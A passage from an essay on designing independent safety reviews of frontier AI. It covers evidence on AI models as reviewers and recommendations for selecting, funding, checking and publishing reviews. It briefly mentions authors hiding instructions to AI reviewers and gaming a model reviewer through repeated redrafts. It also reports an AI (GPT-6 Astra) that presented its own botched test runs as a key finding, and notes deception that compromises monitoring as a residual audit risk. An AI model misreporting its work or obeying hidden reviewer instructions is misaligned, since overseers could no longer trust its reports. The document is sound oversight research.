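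Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. Random error is an unlikely cause, because it would raise disagreement towards 37.5% but not above it, and each model mostly repeated its own choices. More likely, some models had stable but opposing preferences. The published list of more than 60 criteria came from o1, and if each model used its own list, the models may have been measuring different things.

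Running one model twice is also an easier test than the one the human committees faced. It's closer to asking one reviewer to score the same proposal again two weeks later. Comparing models from different companies is a fairer test, and those results were mixed.

Zhao and colleagues used the models' scores to predict how many influential citations a paper would get, and the best model did only slightly better than guessing zero every time. Its predictions were off by 1.92 citations on average. Guessing zero would have been off by about 2.07, the average number of these citations per paper. Predictions from human reviewers' scores were off by nearly 5, which is so much worse than guessing zero that it probably reflects a badly fitting statistical model more than bad reviewers.

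### Models that approve almost everything

A model can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that models judging research tend to be too lenient.

Researchers invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) to rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. After exclusions, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. The scientists rated each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and chance of being true, as well as their own willingness to pursue it. Three AI models then rated hypotheses using the same instructions and nine-point scale.

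The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models gave nearly every idea a score in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. The scientists knew the ideas came from AI, which may have made them stricter, but that can't explain why the models' scores were so close together. The three models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at rejecting weak ideas.

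No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, but two journal reviewers of the same paper agree only about that well. Bao and colleagues measured human consistency on 26,731 conference submissions and found that two independent reviewers preferred the same paper out of a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When models directly compared two hypotheses, they matched the scientist's preference 53–61% of the time, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

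A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better, matching their preferences among biology hypotheses 62–69% of the time. So training can improve a model's judgement, at least where thousands of experts have already given theirs, but nobody has a comparable collection of expert judgements on AI safety.

The test by Zhao and colleagues couldn't measure leniency, because they ranked the papers and accepted a fixed quarter of them. A model that would have accepted every paper could still have produced a stable ranking. The researchers chose this method partly to avoid biases in models' direct accept-or-reject decisions. A safety reviewer has to make that kind of decision, because a system can be safer than three-quarters of the others and still not be safe enough to release.

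Models may also be biased towards work written by AI. In the study by Bao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and the scientists' own hypotheses 6.20. The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 6.67 against 4.36. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so the AI-generated ones could have been more novel. But if the models were biased, a company that used one to check a risk report partly written by AI could get too favourable a review.

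### What happened when conferences tried it

For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system assessed each paper in five stages, from the framing of the problem to the significance of the results. The system could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar each. They contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

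In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in spotting technical errors, with a gap of 0.67 on a scale from −2 to 2. But participants also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and focused more on minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Among reviewers and the people overseeing them, 47% said the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

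People chose whether to answer the survey and knew which reviews came from AI, so enthusiasts may have had too much influence on the results. OpenAI donated the computing credits, and Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, proposed the trial. Because every paper got an AI review, the trial can't show whether the reviews improved the conference's decisions. Only 14% of the reviewers and overseers who answered said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

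The researchers also tested the system on 783 papers into which an AI had inserted a flaw. It found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a model given a single simple instruction. It caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of problems with a paper's claimed significance. Human reviewers found about a quarter of the planted errors in the *BMJ* experiment, but the comparison isn't fair because those were different errors in a different kind of paper, and here a model both planted the flaws and judged whether the review had caught them. The flaws a model inserts may be the ones models detect most easily. The test also didn't count false alarms, so a system that criticized everything would score well.

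Other conferences have given models a smaller role. At ICLR in 2025, a model commented on reviewers' drafts. Zhao and colleagues report that this made the reviews more specific and easier to act on. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) surveyed the AI policies of 111 conferences and journals and tested reviews written by three models. It recommends leaving consequential decisions to people.

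Biswas and colleagues cite a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. If two reviewers consult the same model, their opinions are not fully separate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### When models make the same mistakes

Using several models doesn't solve this problem if they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

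In a second set of 349 models, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same underlying design about 8 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This could be because some of the official answers are wrong, and good models are marked wrong for agreeing on the right ones. But if the pattern is real, using another company's model as the reviewer matters most, yet helps least, when the model under review is one of the best.

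*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much a panel of models loses in this way. The paper uses a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average.

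Suppose two models screen a chatbot's replies, and each misses 20% of the dangerous ones. If their errors were independent, only 4% of the dangerous replies would get past both. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, about 10% would (0.04 + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8).

A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who examined every disagreement could in principle have corrected most of the majority's mistakes, though that could be a lot of work. The panel of nine was unanimously right on only 29% of its items, so checking every split would have meant reviewing about two-thirds of the items, and the reviewer could still have missed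 many of the 51 that all nine got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade other models. These judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. If a company used an older model to test whether a new one had a dangerous skill, the new one might therefore look safer than it is.

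None of these experiments involved a safety review, and shared errors may be more or less common in safety reviews. But the question already matters for outside reviewers, because METR used Anthropic's own models, mostly to analyse data, when it assessed how fast Anthropic was speeding up. Nothing suggests that this distorted the result. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would be a useful check, and using an open-weight model run on Anthropic's computers would avoid sending Anthropic's secrets to a competitor.

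### What models can check

Models are most useful for finding things that a person can verify quickly. Calculations are the easiest case because anyone can rerun them. A model could probably have noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. Models can also compare a risk report with a list of what it should contain, though someone has to decide what belongs on the list. People should see the model's working notes as well as its final review. In the AAAI system, the stage that looked at significance caught 53% of the planted significance problems, but only 45% appeared in the finished reviews.

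A model's search of long records is harder to check. No team could have read all 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms, so it made sense to have a Claude model search them. But reading the conversations a model flags shows only how many were false alarms. To find out what it missed, people also have to read some that it didn't flag. A random sample of those is a weak test for rare events. If staff read 300 out of a million unflagged conversations and find nothing wrong, as many as 10,000 (about 1%) could still be harmful. Hiding known examples in the records and counting how many the model finds would reveal more.

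People also need to check how a model interprets a result. In an experiment in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a safety test, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look incapable. Newer models still need such checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models in its title and four others on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

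Finally, a consistent reviewer is easier to game, because a company can run the same model on its own drafts until one passes. Zhao and colleagues' rewriting system did something similar with scientific papers. It raised the average scores of clearly rejected papers by about 3 points on a ten-point scale without adding any results. Human readers usually preferred the rewritten papers too, so the writing had probably improved, even though the evidence was the same. So anyone relying on a model's approval of a risk report needs to check whether the company added evidence between drafts or only changed the wording. Authors can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a document.

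## How should a safety review be designed, given this evidence?

Nobody has tested a complete design for an AI safety review, but researchers have tested many of the parts in other fields. Randomised trials support some parts, and field data such as inspection records support others. The rest are based on inferences from the ways reviewers usually go wrong. Even the trials were mostly of grant reviewers, accountants or pollution auditors, so the evidence is always a little weaker when applied to AI.

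### Choosing and paying the reviewers

Someone other than the company should choose its outside reviewers, at random if several are qualified. In the Gujarat experiment, a package of changes that included random assignment made pollution auditors' reports far more truthful. The experiment didn't test random assignment alone.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work for AI. Evaluators would bid for a review by submitting a written plan. The body in charge would discard inadequate plans and compare prices only among the rest. The company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't reject evaluators until it got a more lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues would choose among the good bids by rotation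 or competition. A random draw seems safer, because a committee could also favour particular evaluators.

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have a yearly audit by outside auditors who are competent and financially independent of the developers. But Kalkar and colleagues report that the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify.

Evaluators' own rules focus on their ties to the company under review. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the results. Anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, must stay out of the review. The standard also sets minimum conditions for access, time, computing power and control over methods. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, point out that it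 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has access. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard and still worry about not being invited back.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and follows AEF-1, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other reviews. Its public reports disclose which arrangement applied. This is honest, but it does not stop a company from picking the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

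Brundage and colleagues would strictly apply the rule on share ownership only to the person leading the review, because so many AI experts own shares in AI companies. Other team members would disclose their shares. People who recently left the company under review could answer narrow technical questions but not lead. This looks like a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, though no trial has compared it with a stricter rule.

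A central fund should pay the reviewers a fee that covers the work and does not depend on their conclusions. The Gujarat package also included central payment. A fixed fee from the company itself protects less against bias, since the advisers who valued an imaginary company favoured their own side even when their fee was fixed. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators as they complete agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for finding more failures, because a bonus could encourage them to report trivial ones.

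Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviews could be paid for by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in risky settings, or an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they recommend none of the options because there is so little evidence on which works best. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate review. But its loss is capped at the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $200 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for a careful look at the worst outcomes.

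A compulsory levy is probably the best way to fund reviews of catastrophic risks. American companies already pay one to fund the regulator that inspects their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products. Voluntary pools are easier to start, but companies can more easily leave them short of money. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, yet the board still depends on Meta for later top-ups. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first contributors. This would raise money quickly, but the Forum represents the companies, so it shouldn't have any say over who does the reviews.

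The fund should also buy the computing power and model use that reviewers need. METR refuses companies' money but uses the access and tokens they provide for evaluations, research and engineering. Adan and colleagues count this kind of credit as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw it. In twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources never had more than partial independence. That result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval, but it still describes the problem fairly. The fund can't solve all of it, because only the developer can give access to an unreleased model.

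### A fourth reviewer, or a different one

Suppose, for illustration, that a model awaiting release has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of finding it. If their results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5% (0.5³).

The three reviewers may also share a blind spot, perhaps because they learned the same methods from the same people. If there is a 30% chance that such a blind spot keeps them all from finding the flaw, all three will miss it about 39% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.125).

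| Panel | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three similar reviewers | 39% |
| Four similar reviewers | 34% |
| Any number of similar reviewers | At least 30% |
| Three similar reviewers and a different one who finds the flaw half the time | 19% |
| Three similar reviewers and a different one who finds it a quarter of the time | 29% |

A fourth similar reviewer reduces the risk by about four percentage points. A differently trained reviewer who doesn't share the blind spot and finds the flaw half the time reduces it from 39% to about 20%. That reviewer would need to find the flaw only about 11% of the time to be as useful as the fourth similar one.

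Different training doesn't guarantee different blind spots. If the newcomer were also blind in half of the cases where the first three are, the panel would miss the flaw 27% of the time instead of 19%. The blind spot also lowers each of the first three reviewers' own chance of finding the flaw to 35%. Three independent reviewers with that success rate would miss it 27% of the time, so sharing the blind spot accounts for only 11 or 12 of the 39 percentage points.

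Whoever appoints the panel should look for people with different training, employers and methods. For biological risks, that could mean adding a laboratory biologist to a team of AI testers. This advice is an inference, since nobody has measured how often human AI reviewers share blind spots. But Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and AI company staff often move in the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways, which suggests the chance of shared blind spots isn't small.

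### Questions, thresholds and access

Before testing begins, reviewers should record their questions, methods and what results would count as a pass or a fail. The evidence for this is mostly field data. Scorers agreed far more on specific questions about what AI companies disclose than conference committees did on whether a paper was good enough. The 29 teams that studied red cards in football also showed how widely answers can vary when a question is ambiguous.

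A review should ask its panel a specific comparative question, such as how much more often a biology graduate completes a set of planning tasks with the model than with a search engine, instead of asking whether the model is safe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only two instruments that call for this kind of comparison, which tests what a model adds to what people could already do. The plan should also specify who the imagined user is. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes typical users from malicious ones, and a model could easily pass a test designed for typical users but fail one designed for malicious users.

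Reviewers can measure a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers define which risks need review and treat the reviewers' findings as evidence for someone else's decision. Until lawmakers do that, the company should at least publish its threshold for acceptable risk before it sees the results.

A fixed plan mustn't stop reviewers from investigating unexpected results. They can run extra tests, but their report must separate these from the planned ones, because a surprising result is weaker evidence when reviewers have run many tests. The plan also needs a third possible result besides pass and fail, which Kalkar and colleagues call insufficient evidence. Otherwise a company could withhold information and benefit when reviewers find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues go a little further and say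 reviewers should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

How much access reviewers need depends on what they are supposed to conclude. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between written policy and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
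| 2: moderate | Months | Partial view inside key models, internal safety documents, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

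They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though many of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits. The costs are very uncertain, but even $1 million is probably a small part of the cost of developing a leading model. METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved eleven weeks of work, staff interviews and internal data, so it looks closest to level 2.

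The EU's Code of Practice raises a narrower question. It tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- At level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its reasoning. They also get a version without its safety training and basic information about how the company built and tested it.
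- At level 2, they can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- At level 3, they can examine and alter the model's internal workings, and see full reports of the company's own tests.

Charnock and colleagues interpret the code as requiring at least level 1, though it can be read in other ways. They think companies can already reach level 2.

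These levels describe what evaluators can see, and a high one doesn't guarantee a high assurance level, which describes how much they can conclude. A team with complete access to a model's internal workings could still miss that the company had left its safety filters off on another platform, as Anthropic did with its contractors.

For a model that is much more capable than the last one, level 2 access for at least 20 working days is a sensible minimum. Under the code, that is long enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and can't repeat ones that fail. If the decision to release depends on the evaluators' result, they should have level 3 access. In research on openly available models, testers who could see inside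 the models found harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. As of January 2026, outside evaluators hadn't tried such access on a company's closed models.

Reviewers should also keep some of their test questions secret from the company, as SecureBio does, so that the company can't train a model to pass them.

### Scoring, discussion and dissent

Each reviewer should write down findings and a risk estimate before seeing the company's conclusion or other reviewers' scores. There is good trial evidence for hiding the scores, because medical researchers often changed their ratings after seeing invented ones. The evidence for hiding the company's conclusion is weaker. Accountants leaned towards a client's unaudited figures, but in another experiment, auditors who worked out the right answer first were no stricter with the client.

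Hiding the company's conclusion from reviewers at first still takes little effort. The company can hand over its data, test records and description of safeguards, then send its argument a week or two later. Reviewers will guess that the company thinks the model is safe, since it wants to release it, but they won't yet know its figures or which evidence it chose to emphasise. They should read the argument when it arrives, because it may clear up something they misunderstood.

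At least two people should score every important question independently of each other. This gives the company a second opinion and, over many reviews, would produce the reliability data that AI safety lacks. Brundage and colleagues want analysts to publish how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

The reviewers should then meet to discuss the evidence and correct mistakes, but the report should keep their original scores, since discussion didn't bring the two Finnish grant panels closer together. The conference trial on herding suggests that elaborate rules about who speaks first are unnecessary.

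A vote is a bad way to deal with a serious finding. In the example with three reviewers, a panel that acts only if at least two of them find the flaw would fail to act 65% of the time (1 − 0.70 × 0.50), because two or more find it only half the time when it is outside their shared blind spot. If one finding were enough, the panel would fail to act only 39% of the time.

Letting any one reviewer block a release would create too many false alarms, though. If each of the three reviewers independently objected to 10% of safe models, at least one would object to 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). A single serious finding should therefore delay the release while someone outside the panel tries to reproduce the problem. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar check for disputed findings, done by a separate panel whose funding neither the company nor the original reviewers can block.

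If the reviewers still disagree, the report should give each reviewer's final estimate and reasons, including any that the majority rejected. This recommendation is an inference from the conference committees in which one group spotted a faulty proof that the other had missed. The lead reviewer should also sign the report. Some field evidence supports this, since Brundage and colleagues cite research in which signatures improved the results of financial audits.

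### Redaction and publication

The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, with its comments on the record. If it also fixes problems, reviewers should publish their judgement of the original version as well as the new one, as METR did in March 2026.

Before the review starts, the reviewer and the company should agree on what kinds of information the company can remove. Someone independent of both should settle disputes about whether a passage qualifies. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results, and it says whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. These rules wouldn't have been enough for METR's November assessment, because Anthropic removed so much of the key evidence. In such cases, a second team should see the full evidence, reach its own conclusion and publish it. This recommendation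 is inferred from a few cases, but it addresses the problem more directly than a longer note about the redactions would.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of the result, its scope and its limits. This arrangement could become an excuse for telling the public very little. The public version should leave out only what is dangerous or truly confidential, for the reasons Cotra gives for openness. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute also favours openness by default but would withhold details such as data on biological weapons or effective ways around a model's safeguards.

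A safety review should come out before the model does, unlike METR's March review. It should also list the version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the changes that would make its verdict out of date. Nobody has tested whether these details change how readers use the review.

### Checking and replacing reviewers

A second team should repeat a random sample of reviews without knowing the first team's answers. This is one of the best-supported steps. The Gujarat package included back-checks, and field data on auditors whom the American regulator could inspect also support them. Kalkar and colleagues would also repeat the most consequential reviews and any that attract credible complaints. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported work at their own expense, and those with serious or repeated failures would lose out on new assignments.

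A second team of AI reviewers may share the first team's errors, so the checks should include some cases with known answers, such as a model with a planted flaw. Forensic laboratories already test their examiners this way, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping such cases into AI evaluators' routine work where possible. A perfect score on a small test would still prove little. Someone who finds 74% of such flaws has about a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten (0.74¹⁰).

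The lead reviewer should change every few years, one person at a time. Evidence on rotation is mixed, with clearer benefits in China than in the United States. It doesn't justify forcing whole organisations out on a fixed schedule when there are so few of them. It makes more sense to have a different organisation do an occasional review, much as state and federal bank examiners take turns. Only the body that appointed a reviewer should be able to remove that person, because the careful appointment process would do very little to protect reviewers' independence if the company could remove them.

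### What changes for internal reviewers

Most official rules let organisations assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 136 provisions, of which 90 allow self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow both). So the design of internal reviews will matter even if outside reviews improve.

A company's own staff depend on it financially, so it shouldn't present their verdict as an outside opinion. It can still keep the people launching the model from deciding reviewers' pay and promotion, and avoid tying reviewers' bonuses to release dates. The Frontier Model Forum thinks internal assessors can do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the company's own tests and build its safeguards. That is plausible, but outsiders should check how independent the assessors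 are in each case.

Internal reviewers should write their estimates separately too, and the same trial evidence supports this. Their dissent should be handled differently, because publishing every internal objection could discourage people from writing them down. It should reach the board before the chief executive decides on a release, and outside reviewers should be able to read it.

Internal staff also need powers that outsiders don't. They should be able to pause a dangerous process within minutes, without waiting for a panel to be appointed. They should also regularly check that safeguards are running, including on systems nobody plans to release. The evidence for these two rules comes from a handful of incidents, but both are small burdens compared with the failures they could prevent.

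### Too few experts, leaks, delay and lost knowledge

The shortage of experts is the most serious objection. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations and government institutes probably had only a few hundred people evaluating the safety of advanced AI full time. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months. If ten companies each released six models a year, and each review took six people four months, as Apollo Research planned for its work at OpenAI, reviewing every model would occupy 120 people full time. That would be a large share of the field, and back-checks would require more people.

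So companies shouldn't review every model in equal depth. They could review a small update briefly and spend longer on a big jump in ability. The UK institute passes on its French counterpart's advice to start with what matters most to the decision when time and expertise are short. Much of the work doesn't need an AI specialist. A statistician can check a survey, and a security tester can find out whether a filter is on. The blind-spot example suggests such people may be more valuable than another expert of the usual kind.

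Leaks are a risk because reviewers may see secrets worth a great deal to competitors, and a reviewer who works with several companies could unintentionally carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend familiar precautions such as temporary accounts, records of what people open, and tools that let evaluators study a model without copying it. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, describes the security risks of different kinds of access in a report supported by Google. Companies can also show the most sensitive evidence to only one or two reviewers, but then the evidence that matters most gets the fewest independent opinions. Confidentiality agreements must leave reviewers free to say that their access was inadequate or that they disagree with the company.

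Twenty working days is about half of a two-month release cycle, so companies have some reason to complain about delay. But much of the work can start earlier. Reviewers can agree on questions and thresholds while the company is still training the model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that advice on test design is most useful before the design is final. They can also test earlier versions, then repeat the key tests on the final one. If the model has changed too much for that to be enough, the release should wait. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the rule should apply to every leading developer rather than be dropped.

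Replacing reviewers loses knowledge. When Italian companies changed audit firms, the new firms needed more hours in their first year. Changing one person at a time limits the loss, and the outgoing reviewer can stay available to explain how the company works. The new reviewer should get the old files at the start, but should write down a first estimate before reading the old verdicts, to avoid simply adopting them.
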